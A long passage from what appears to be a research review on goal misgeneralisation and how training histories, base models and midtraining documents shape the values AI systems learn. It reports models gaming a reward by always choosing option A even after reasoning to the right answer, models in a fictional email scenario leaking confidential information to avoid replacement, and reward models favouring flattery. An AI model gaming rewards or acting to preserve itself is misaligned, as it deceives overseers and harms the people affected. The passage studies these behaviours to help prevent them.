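Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. In mazes where the red line wasn't in the way, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. This looks like a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with that reading. The game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible and trained over 1,000 agents. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in their random seed, a number that determined each network's starting parameters and the mazes it trained in.

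With a red line against a yellow gem, most of the first 100 agents still strongly preferred the gem. But when the researchers tested the same agents with a green line, many preferred the line and others the gem. This is probably because computers store images in separate red, green and blue channels, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent could therefore learn to find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel. One that used the green channel would still find a green line, while one that used the red channel would find only the gem. Neither would have learned "yellow" in the human sense, and an experimenter thinking only about colour and shape could easily have overlooked the channels.

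Further tests partly support the explanation. When 100 new agents trained on a black background had to choose between a red line and a green line, roughly equal numbers preferred each. An agent's choice between these lines also predicted its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, but explained only 56% of the variation. Agents trained to find a red line on black had only one channel to use, so the researchers expected them to generalise correctly. Instead, the agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, a result that remains unexplained.

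Rare outcomes are harder to study. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was both highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trains a single large model can't tell whether it is such an outlier, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that training hundreds of copies of a frontier model to find out would be infeasible.

### Do agents have consistent preferences?

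If the seed can change what an agent pursues, its choices in unfamiliar situations might be too erratic to predict. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether they could be predicted, using 298 agents in small mazes. The goal in each maze was an object with one of three colours (red, blue or black) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring). An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step.

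Twelve agents trained on a single goal, one for each combination of colour and shape. Another 96 trained on one goal and then on a second. For the remaining 190, some of the training mazes also contained a distractor, a different object that did not affect the reward. Each training stage lasted 3 million steps.

The researchers then tested each agent on pairs of objects. They added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran 100 episodes per pair and recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

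To check for consistency, they gave each object a score for each agent and related the scores to the agent's choices with the same kind of formula that reward models use. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the held-out pairs. Such scores could not fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Training did not reward consistency between pairs, so this result was far from guaranteed.

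This makes the scores a reasonable summary of what each agent pursued, and averaging them over all objects with a given feature shows how much the agent valued that feature. It does not mean that anyone could have predicted an agent's choices from its training, because the scores came from watching the same agent make similar choices.

In these averages, some features gained more value than others from the same amount of training. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. The cross was the most salient feature overall, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, was the least salient.

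Early goals also persisted. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly valued blue things and diamonds, although it got no reward for either in the second stage. On average, agents valued features that appeared only in their first goal much more than otherwise similar agents that had never trained on those features did.

Order mattered mainly when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. This resembles blocking in animals. The agent's existing preference for red already helped it considerably in reaching the new goal, so further training raised the value of crosses less. The learning curves fit this account too. Performance often dropped when the goal changed, but not in some cases where the agent already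 pursued a feature of the new goal.

### Predicting an agent's preferences from its training

Brown and Young predict these preferences with a method called *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers. The method has four steps.

1. **Describe each object.** A list $\phi$ has one entry for each of the four colours and six shapes. The entries for the object's own colour and shape are 1 and the others are 0.
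2. **Give the object a value.** The ten numbers, $w$, start out equal. A grid of weights, $S$, converts them into feature values, and the object's value is $v = \phi \cdot Sw$, the sum of the values of its colour and shape. The probability that the simulated agent reaches the object when it is alone in the maze is $P = \sigma(v)$, so a higher value makes success more likely.
3. **Simulate the training.** The method adjusts $w$ in small steps to increase $P + \tau h(P)$, where $h(P) = -P\log P - (1-P)\log(1-P)$ is largest when $P$ is one half. This second term stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. For a second training stage, the method continues from wherever the first one ended.
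4. **Fit the settings.** $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value contain 57 adjustable numbers, which are the same for every agent. The researchers chose them so that the simulated agents' choices matched the real ones as closely as possible.

The third step explains the effects of persistence and order. The derivative of $P + \tau h(P)$ with respect to $P$ is $1 - \tau v$, and the chain rule then gives the direction in which $w$ moves:

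$$\nabla_w J = (1 - \tau v)\,P(1-P)\,S^{T}\phi$$

Here $J$ stands for $P + \tau h(P)$. The change stops when $v = 1/\tau$. If training starts from $w_0$, where the goal's value is $v_0$, it therefore ends at

$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - v_0}{\lVert S^{T}\phi \rVert^2}\,S^{T}\phi$$

The numerator is the gap between the goal's final value and its current value. As in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a goal's features share this one gap, and training changes their values only enough to close it. Values from earlier stages therefore persist unless closing the gap requires changing them.

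For a simple worked example, suppose that all values start at zero and each stage runs until the values stop changing. With the fitted $\tau$ of 0.698, the goal's value rises to about 1.43.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
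| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The agents in the last two rows trained on the same two goals in opposite orders. The cross ends with a value of 0.82 if it came first and 0.36 if it came second. In the third row, the diamond keeps nearly all its value through a stage that never rewarded it. The small negative values arise because $S$ also lets training on one feature change the value of another. Brown and Young call this *feature confusion* and observed it in the real agents.

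The researchers measured how well the method worked using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities exactly match the observed ones. The table compares the method with simpler versions of it. For the last column, the researchers fitted the settings only to agents with one training stage, then predicted the choices of agents with two.

| Method | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one stage, tested on two |
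|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| The same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| The same, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Treating all outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Predictions based on only the last goal were much worse than those based on the whole history, while ignoring the order of the stages made them only slightly worse. Order has a large effect for some pairs of goals but accounts for little of the overall variation. Settings fitted to three quarters of the training histories gave a divergence of 0.153 on the rest, so the good fit was not just a result of having 57 numbers to adjust.

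The method identified the more popular object in 87.7% of clear-cut pairs by one count and in 79.0% by another, which ignored episodes where the agent reached neither object. Leaving them out can't change which object the agent reached more often, so the two figures must cover different sets of pairs. The lower one probably includes more pairs in which the agent rarely reached either object. Both figures come from agents that were used to fit the method's settings.

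### Limits of the maze experiments

Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that a single comparison, such as the one between the red cross and the red diamond, could come out differently in another run. Averages over many similar agents should be fairly safe from this.

Salience also seems to depend on the set-up. Shape usually mattered more than colour in Brown and Young's mazes, whereas agents trained on the yellow line mostly followed colour. The experiments used different networks, objects and picture sizes, so it is unclear which difference explains the result. To use latent policy gradients in a new setting, researchers would first have to train many agents there to measure the saliences.

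A harder problem is that the method needs a list of features. Brown and Young designed the objects, so they knew that only colour and shape varied. Nobody has such a list for the situations a chatbot encounters, and the episode with the colour channels shows that a network may use a feature people would not think to include. The method also adds up the values of separate features, which would not work for a concept like justice that depends on how features are related. I think the method's most useful lesson for larger systems is the qualitative one that two training histories ending with the same goal can produce agents that pursue different things.

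### When the right answer is always A

Language models can also learn such correlates. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train ten open-weight models on school mathematics problems turned into multiple-choice questions. The models had to write out their reasoning before choosing an option, and were rewarded for the right format and the right choice. In one version, the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but a model could earn the same reward by solving the problems or by always choosing A.

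On 135 new problems with the answers shuffled, many of the smaller models chose A almost every time. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 99% of the problems and got 26% right, about the same as guessing, compared with 67% when it had trained on shuffled answers. Llama 3.1-8B got 31% right, compared with 82% after training on shuffled answers. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, possibly because a model that already gets nearly everything right has little extra reward to gain from choosing A. But the researchers found that size alone did not determine which models learned to choose A.

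Some models still worked out the correct answer before choosing the wrong option. Qwen2.5-3B could still do the mathematics, although its choices no longer depended on it. In one example, it correctly calculated that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, and then chose A. It is uncertain how often this happened. A simple check of the last number in the reasoning found it in 19% of the model's answers, while another language model, acting as judge, found it in 66%.

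The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 72–80% of the time, compared with 24–32% after training on shuffled answers. Mishra and colleagues then asked it to choose between a career of killing people for money and one of honest work. With killing as option A, it chose killing in 84% of 50 samples, compared with 4% before the training. When they swapped the options, it never chose killing. Without this diverging case, the model would have seemed to prefer violence.

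Continued training on shuffled answers helped some models much more than others. After 200 further steps, Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose killing 70% of the time when killing was option A. These tests were small, the models are far behind current ones, and real training data would rarely contain such a perfect correlate. But the tests do show that a language model can use the intended concept in its reasoning and still act on something else.

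### Asking which goal was meant

More rewards of the same kind can't rule out the wrong goal. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) concerns two goals that have the same best behaviour in every training situation but very different best behaviour elsewhere. If training can produce any capable agent that earns the full reward, then it can produce one that pursues the unintended goal. The lemma leaves out inductive bias, so it doesn't show how likely this is. But it means that a remedy has to either change the learner's bias or add information about situations where the two goals require different behaviour.

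Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) added one bit of human input to an agent's training in *CoinRun*. The agent, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), first trained on ordinary levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels in which the coin had moved, without receiving any reward. It compared these new scenes with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person could provide the one bit by looking at an image of success under each candidate and picking the intended one. The agent then trained on the new levels with the chosen function as its reward.

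| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidate goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.7% |

The first row shows how often an agent gets the coin by accident. Over that baseline, standard training added less than 4 percentage points and ACE with the human choice added 16. ACE still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Armstrong and colleagues give no score for an agent trained with the true reward on moved coins, so it's hard to tell whether the ACE agent failed to pursue the coin or failed to reach it. The algorithm is also proprietary, so outsiders can't examine how it found the right two candidates.

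*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes DivDis, a method for classifiers that works on the same principle. It trains one network with two or more output layers, called *heads*. Every head has to fit the labelled examples, but the heads' answers also have to be statistically independent on a set of unlabelled examples in which the features don't always indicate the same answer. Independence means that knowing one head's answer doesn't help to predict another's. Rewarding disagreement would not be enough, because a head could always give the opposite answer to another while using the same feature.

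The network then selects the unlabelled examples on which its heads differ most, a person labels a few of them, and the head that gets the most right is chosen. If one head had learned to detect kindness and another had learned to detect smiles, a single label for a kind act without a smile would be enough to choose between them.

In one test, the training photographs showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. Two networks were trained separately, and the better one was chosen afterwards using labels. Its accuracy was 36.0% on the combination of bird and background it found hardest, because both networks tended to learn the background. DivDis reached 82.4% on its hardest combination. DivDis was also tested on the stacked pictures of digits and vehicles, where networks had ignored the vehicles. With the vehicle as the intended feature, it got more than 75% right on new combinations,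 while standard training did no better than chance.

DivDis needs suitable unlabelled examples. If smiles accompany kindness in those examples too, a head for kindness and a head for smiles won't give independent answers, and the method will push at least one of them towards something else. It also needs enough heads to include the intended concept, and two heads can represent only two of the 64 rules that fitted the labels in the earlier example. On a set of celebrity photographs where the correlation was strong but imperfect, DivDis reached 55% accuracy on the hardest group, compared with 81% for the best of the other methods, when the researchers tuned each method for that group.

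### Searching for the levels where goals diverge

Another approach is to train more often on cases where the two goals diverge. Ordinary training maximises the average reward, so rare cases have little influence. Suppose an agent can score between 0 and 1 on each level, and the goals diverge on 1 level in 100. An agent that pursues the correlate might score 1 on the other 99 levels and 0 on that one, for an average of 0.99. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could therefore produce this agent.

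Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose judging the agent by its *regret* instead, which is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own score:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's way of behaving, $\theta$ is the level and $V$ is the expected score. An adversary chooses the levels on which the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains to reduce it. Against the agent in the example, the adversary would choose only the level where the goals diverge, and the shortfall would rise from 0.01 to 1. The researchers proved that an agent within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result in this contest is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible expected score on any mix of the available levels.

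Real adversaries are less than ideal, and the researchers tested two of them in small mazes. One replayed levels on which the agent had shown high regret, and the other also made edited copies of those levels. When the cheese usually lay in the corner, ordinary training produced agents that went to the corner unless about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. With either adversary, 1% was enough to prevent this. When the cheese usually lay on a dish, ordinary training also worked with the cheese off the dish in only 1% of levels. So the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general threshold.

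The editing adversary did best when it was given the highest possible score on every level, preventing most of the problem in all three kinds of maze even when the goals diverged in only 1 level in 100,000. In practice, the adversary usually has to estimate that score from the best one the agent has achieved so far, and with this estimate it did worse than ordinary training in the maze with keys and chests. When there were few chests, an agent seldom opened many of them by chance, so its best score was a poor estimate of the highest possible one. If training contained no diverging levels at all, replaying old levels could not help, and the editing adversary succeeded only when its edits could create diverging levels.

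Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct on the diverging levels. This is easy to ensure in a maze, where code can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. For a value such as kindness, an adversary might find the blunt but kind answers that the training data lacked, but people would still have to judge them. If the raters mistook bluntness for unkindness, the search would concentrate training on the cases they got wrong.

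## How much does earlier training decide which value the same labels teach?

The maze agents began training with random parameters, so anything that favoured one goal over another had to come from the network's design, the training or chance. A reward model usually begins as a *base model*, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. Training on more text made RoBERTa more likely to adopt a grammatical rule when the labels also fitted a surface rule. It might also affect which values a reward model learns from its labels.

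### The greatest thing ever

Language models handle text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each model has a fixed list of them. Researchers can therefore have a reward model score every possible one-token answer to a question. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier study in which members of the team did this for the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

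To find out whether this was typical, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading open-weight reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. They used 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing. Scoring every token for every version would have taken too much computing, so here they scored only words from dictionaries that psychologists compiled. One dictionary lists words for *agency*, which concerns individual goals ("success", "freedom", "ability"), and *communion*, which concerns relationships ("love", "family", "friends").

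Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers to "the best thing" than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for "the worst thing". The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The two families also differed on a second dictionary, of moral words. For the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher, and Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher.

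Llama-based models favour agency more than Gemma-based models do, but they still favour communion over agency. Among the tokens that both families share, the ten highest-scoring answers of a Gemma-based model included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. For a Llama-based model, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The ten models also differed in other ways, including size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion, so size might have produced the difference. Christian and colleagues therefore examined the language models from which the ten were built.

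### What would turn Gemma into Llama?

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so researchers can rank its answers by probability without a reward model. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same split between communion and agency, both in their chat versions and in their pretrained versions, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

Christian and colleagues also compared the language models as if one had been the result of training the other on a reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually raises a model's reward while penalising it for moving away from the starting model. If $\pi_1$ is the starting model, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the weight on the reward, the ideal result gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with a probability proportional to $\pi_1(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$. Calling that result $\pi_2$ and solving for the reward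 gives

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. Any two language models therefore define a reward that would turn one into the other.

In practice, the raw ratio is most extreme for junk tokens that neither model would produce, so the team multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. If Gemma gives a word a probability of 1% and Llama gives it 4%, the log ratio is 1.39 and the weighted score is about 0.035. A junk token with a probability of one in a billion for Gemma and one in a million for Llama has a log ratio of 6.9, but its weighted score is only about 0.0000035.

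With Gemma 2 2B as the starting point and Llama 3.2 3B as the result, "Freedom" scored highest of the 85,517 tokens the two models share, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. The team then compared all the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and with one exception the gap grew as either model got larger.

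### Identical labels from two starting points

In the most direct test, Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same settings and preference comparisons. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and scored all its tokens.

When a Gemma-based model and a Llama-based model were trained on a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved copies. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy". The models' word rankings settled about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained.

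The team used a second dataset to train on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons. The gap shrank with more data and had largely closed at around 100,000 comparisons. The choice of dataset made little difference.

That figure does not apply to other models. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. Another team had trained Gemma- and Llama-based reward models on more than 630,000 comparisons, and these still differed markedly. Their training method was designed to preserve the language model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its leanings too.

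Preference data mostly compare whole answers to ordinary requests, so they presumably contain little about whether love is greater than freedom. If so, the ranking comes from the base model rather than the labels. This also explains why the gap persists in models that do well on standard tests, since those tests resemble the training comparisons. The gap doesn't make either family wrong, because nobody had specified how a reward model should rank love and freedom. One-word answers are also very different from conversations, although the team found similar patterns in earlier work when it searched for high-scoring answers of several words.

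### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

If a base model's leanings affect what labels teach, a developer could try to set those leanings on purpose. A *model spec* is a document describing how a developer wants its model to behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues, working with Anthropic, trained language models on many synthetic documents discussing such a spec. This stage is called *midtraining* because it comes after pretraining and before fine-tuning on examples of the desired behaviour.

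Their simplest experiment used chats in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone with these preferences might like affordable things, American things, or just those cheeses. They first trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by a liking for America. They then trained both copies on the same cheese chats.

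The two models learned different values. The first preferred more affordable items in areas that the chats never covered, such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Li and colleagues repeated the training with four random seeds. Control models trained on the documents and on general instructions, but not on the cheese chats, expressed the values less. Training on the cheese chats therefore strengthened the values, although none of the test questions was about cheese.

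However, the documents named the model and connected its tastes to a value. The published training data for *Model Spec Midtraining* include an invented survey of Llama's tastes in American food and a review of an organic Monterey Jack under Llama's byline. Training on these documents was more like explaining a rule to the model first than leaving it to work out the rule from examples. In an online discussion of the paper, one of the researchers adds that the base model trained on them before instruction training taught it that it was Llama.

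Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. They put models in charge of a fictional company's email, where each model discovered that it might be replaced and could try to prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking confidential information. Training on documents plus examples of good behaviour cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on examples with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. The examples were all simple conversations, so the improvement carried over to a very different setting. With much more fine-tuning data, though, the examples with reasoning caught up with the combined method on Qwen3-32B.

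In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a follow-up on a much more capable model, Gemini 3 Flash, in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*. Chat examples of the desired traits improved behaviour on all four safety tests. Documents describing Gemini with those traits improved it on most of the tests, often adding to the gain from the chats. The team took many weeks to get this to work, and during that time the documents often damaged the model's general abilities. The models also learned to list the traits on request before they learned to act on them reliably.

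In one of the team's failures, the model learned a correlate of the intended behavior. To teach it to use its initiative appropriately, the team wrote examples in which it asked for clarification of vague requests. Each example was sensible, but all of them involved asking for clarification, and the model began to do so even when asked "What is 1+1?".

### Documents that made little difference

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reported a more discouraging result. The researchers took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well in difficult situations, and another on the same number about AI systems that behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

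On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were small. On chat tests less like the documents, the good and bad examples mostly had similar effects, and both copies did at least as well as the one without documents. On one broad test of concern for human well-being, the copy with the bad examples did better than the copy with the good ones. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the averages did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that both sets of documents may have made the subject of alignment more salient to the model, however the AI in the story behaved.

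The three projects differed in several respects at once:

| | Li and colleagues | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the documents | The model's own spec and the reasons for it | Gemini showing particular traits | Other AI systems behaving well or badly |
| Model | 8 to 32 billion parameters | Gemini 3 Flash | The size of o4-mini |
| Later training | Examples of the same values | Examples of the same traits | Mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training |
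| Effect far from the training cases | Large | Positive on most tests | No consistent effect |

The later training is probably the most important difference. In the email tests, Li and colleagues found that the documents alone had much less effect than the documents combined with examples. OpenAI's model never received examples of the desired behaviour. On this reading, the documents help a model interpret ambiguous labels, so they have little effect when no such labels follow.

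The subject of the documents may also matter, because a story about some other AI gives a model less reason to behave the same way than a document that names the model does. OpenAI's documents included the characters' reasons, so missing reasons are not the obvious cause. Size alone is a weak explanation, because the method had some success on Gemini 3 Flash. But none of the three projects varied these factors one at a time.

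### Two per cent of the examples

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) varied the later training directly. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. The clerk can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter, under which the choice depends on a crew's qualifications and how little work it has had, but never on its price. One set of documents described clerks who followed the charter, and another described clerks who maximised profit.

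The researchers then trained the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In a variant, they replaced 164 of these, or 2%, with examples that favoured the motive the documents had not described. They then tested the models on cases where the two motives led to different choices. The results below are for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, after 190 million tokens of training in this stage.

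| Motive in the documents | Later examples | Choices that followed the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

The first and third rows reproduce the cheese result in a new setting and at a larger scale. The other rows show how weak the effect was once a few labels contradicted it. By the same arithmetic as for kindness and warmth, the charter rule needs about 1,160 extra bits to mark 164 exceptions among 8,192 examples, plus a few hundred to name the crews that the examples chose instead. If the model had been an ideal compressor, the head start that all those documents gave the charter would have been smaller than this total. Profit held up better than the charter, perhaps because the idea of maximising profit had already appeared many times in the pretraining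 data.

The model trained on the charter documents explained and endorsed the charter about as often after the 2% of contrary examples as before them, so talking to the models would not have revealed the change.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' influence. The documents made a 34% difference to how often Gemma 4 26B followed the charter after it had trained on ambiguous worked examples, but only an 8% difference after reinforcement learning on the same task without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. This weaker influence makes OpenAI's result less surprising, since its models also went through reinforcement learning. But Baines and colleagues note that *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefits of documents about Anthropic's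 constitution for Claude could survive later reinforcement learning.

The documents also only partly made up for missing examples of particular rules. In another test, all the examples favoured the charter, but the model could get every one right using just five of the charter's seven clauses. Documents covering all seven raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. Those documents contained worked demonstrations of the two clauses, and the gain shrank when the researchers replaced the demonstrations with descriptions.

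Even training on unrelated material can weaken the effect. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), documents about compassion for animals initially taught that value better than question-and-answer pairs did, but the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. The documents also contained about 27 times as much relevant text, so their format may not explain the initial advantage.

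Baines and colleagues ran most of their conditions with a single random seed, and they expect that AI companies have better training recipes than theirs. With those caveats, earlier training seems to matter most when the labels fit several values, and a small share of examples for which those values imply different labels can outweigh it. Developers who rely on documents to instill the right motive therefore need to be very sure that almost none of their later examples reward a different one.

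### From economics to everything else

Earlier training can also extend a value much further than a developer intends. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. One set of answers leaned right, favouring, for example, free markets and low public spending, and another leaned left. Both sets were dry, academic and factually defensible, and covered only economics.

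The models' answers then shifted in the matching direction on criminal justice, the environment and even everyday subjects such as food and holidays. Their answers to questions chosen as neutral, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. When asked which way to turn at a fork in a path, the model with right-leaning training also favored turning right over turning left.

Graham and colleagues asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?" In 28% of its answers, the right-leaning model produced unprompted content that another language model rated as extreme, compared with none for the original GPT-4.1. The left-leaning model defended political violence when asked a more leading question.

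The 200 answers fit at least two concepts: "answer economics questions like this" and "answer like a person with these politics". Under the size principle, people who assumed the economics examples were drawn at random would favour the narrower concept. But fine-tuning trains the model to predict each answer from its question, not to predict which questions appear, so the absence of other subjects is not evidence for the narrow concept. The base model was also trained on a great deal of human writing in which opinions on markets, crime and the environment occur together, and this may make the broad concept easy for it to use.

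A comparison with prompting supports this explanation in part. Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt instead of fine-tuning it. This reproduced most of the shift on new economics questions. On other subjects, it tended to move the answers in the same direction but much less, and the right-leaning examples often hardly moved them. So the original model had already linked the opinions to some extent, and fine-tuning strengthened the links. In slides on the study, Graham and colleagues say they don't really know the mechanism. The fine-tuned models seemed to adopt particular characters, which did not always fit a political camp. One trained on a classical-music snob's opinions moved left on the environment and right on some social questions.

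More realistic data also produced the shift. Practical finance advice with a political slant produced about three quarters of the average shift, and left-leaning advice on workplace policy produced about 90%. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data halved the shift to the left and removed most of the shift to the right.

The direction of the effect is better established than its size, which depends on the measure and the model. A language model did most of the scoring, although the pattern also appeared in multiple-choice questions that needed no judge. On an established survey of political opinions, the score moved only from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. The average shifts in Gemma 3 12B were smaller than in GPT-4.1, one about a fifth as large and the other about half.

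### Length and flattery

Some correlates are so common in reward models that researchers have named them. *Length bias* means scoring longer answers higher whatever their quality, and *sycophancy* means scoring an answer higher because it agrees with the user. To reduce length bias, developers have tried balancing the lengths of the answers in each comparison, penalising length during training, and building networks that score length separately from quality.

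Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a more general method in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They assume that a small set of hidden variables generates each text, and that some of these are spurious, such as those behind its length, while the rest reflect what people intend to reward. They aim to recover the non-spurious variables and train the reward model on those alone. They prove two results about when the data *identify* these variables, meaning that the data uniquely determine the information they contain, but not how a network encodes it.

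The first result applies when developers can measure the spurious attribute, for example by counting words. The text must contain enough information to recover all the hidden variables. Changing the attribute must visibly change the distribution of the spurious hidden variables, and the intended ones must be statistically independent of the attribute.

Independence is hard to satisfy, because a correlate causes trouble precisely when it accompanies the intended concept. In the example where kindness, smiles and praise always occur together, kindness is not independent of smiles, so the method would count kindness as spurious and discard it too. Like the remedies for goal misgeneralisation, the method needs at least some examples in which one occurs without the other.

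For the practical version, Ng and colleagues trained a network to compress each text into two groups of variables and reconstruct the text from them, with a penalty if the first group contained any information about the spurious attribute. The reward model then used only the first group.

The flattery test used questions in which the user also suggests an answer. In the training data, the phrase "Yes, you are right" usually appeared in the preferred answer, and the test sets weakened or reversed that link. A second test used shoe reviews, and the reward model had to prefer the correct label, "positive" or "negative". In training, the positive reviews mentioned colour and the negative ones mentioned size. The table gives each model's accuracy on the test set where it scored lowest.

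| Reward model | Flattery | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 47% | 31% |
| An earlier method that penalises reliance on the attribute | 54% | 34% |
| Ng and colleagues' method | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

At its worst, standard training did worse than chance, as expected if the model relied on the correlate after the link reversed. The new method was much more robust, but its score of 63% is still poor. Most of the remaining errors on the flattery test probably came from the small underlying language models, since accuracy stayed within 5 percentage points of that of a reward model trained without the misleading phrase. The text experiments did not include length.

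Someone also has to name the attribute before the method can remove it. Length is easy to name, but few developers would have thought to check whether their reward model preferred freedom over love.

The second theoretical result drops this requirement and uses disagreement between raters instead. It assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables, that the raters differ enough in their weights, that every rater cares about all the intended variables, and that no spurious variable influences every rater. For example, if one rater likes long answers and another likes flattery, they share only the intended variables. If all the raters like flattery, the method counts flattery as part of what people value.

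## Is the intended value simpler than its correlates?

The correlate "what the raters would approve of" fits preference labels better than any value does, because the labels come from the raters' approval. If raters are careless or easily flattered, it predicts both their mistakes and their sound judgements. Whether a learner adopts this correlate or the value the raters were trying to express depends partly on which is simpler for that learner, and researchers disagree about which one is.

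### A concept the learner already has

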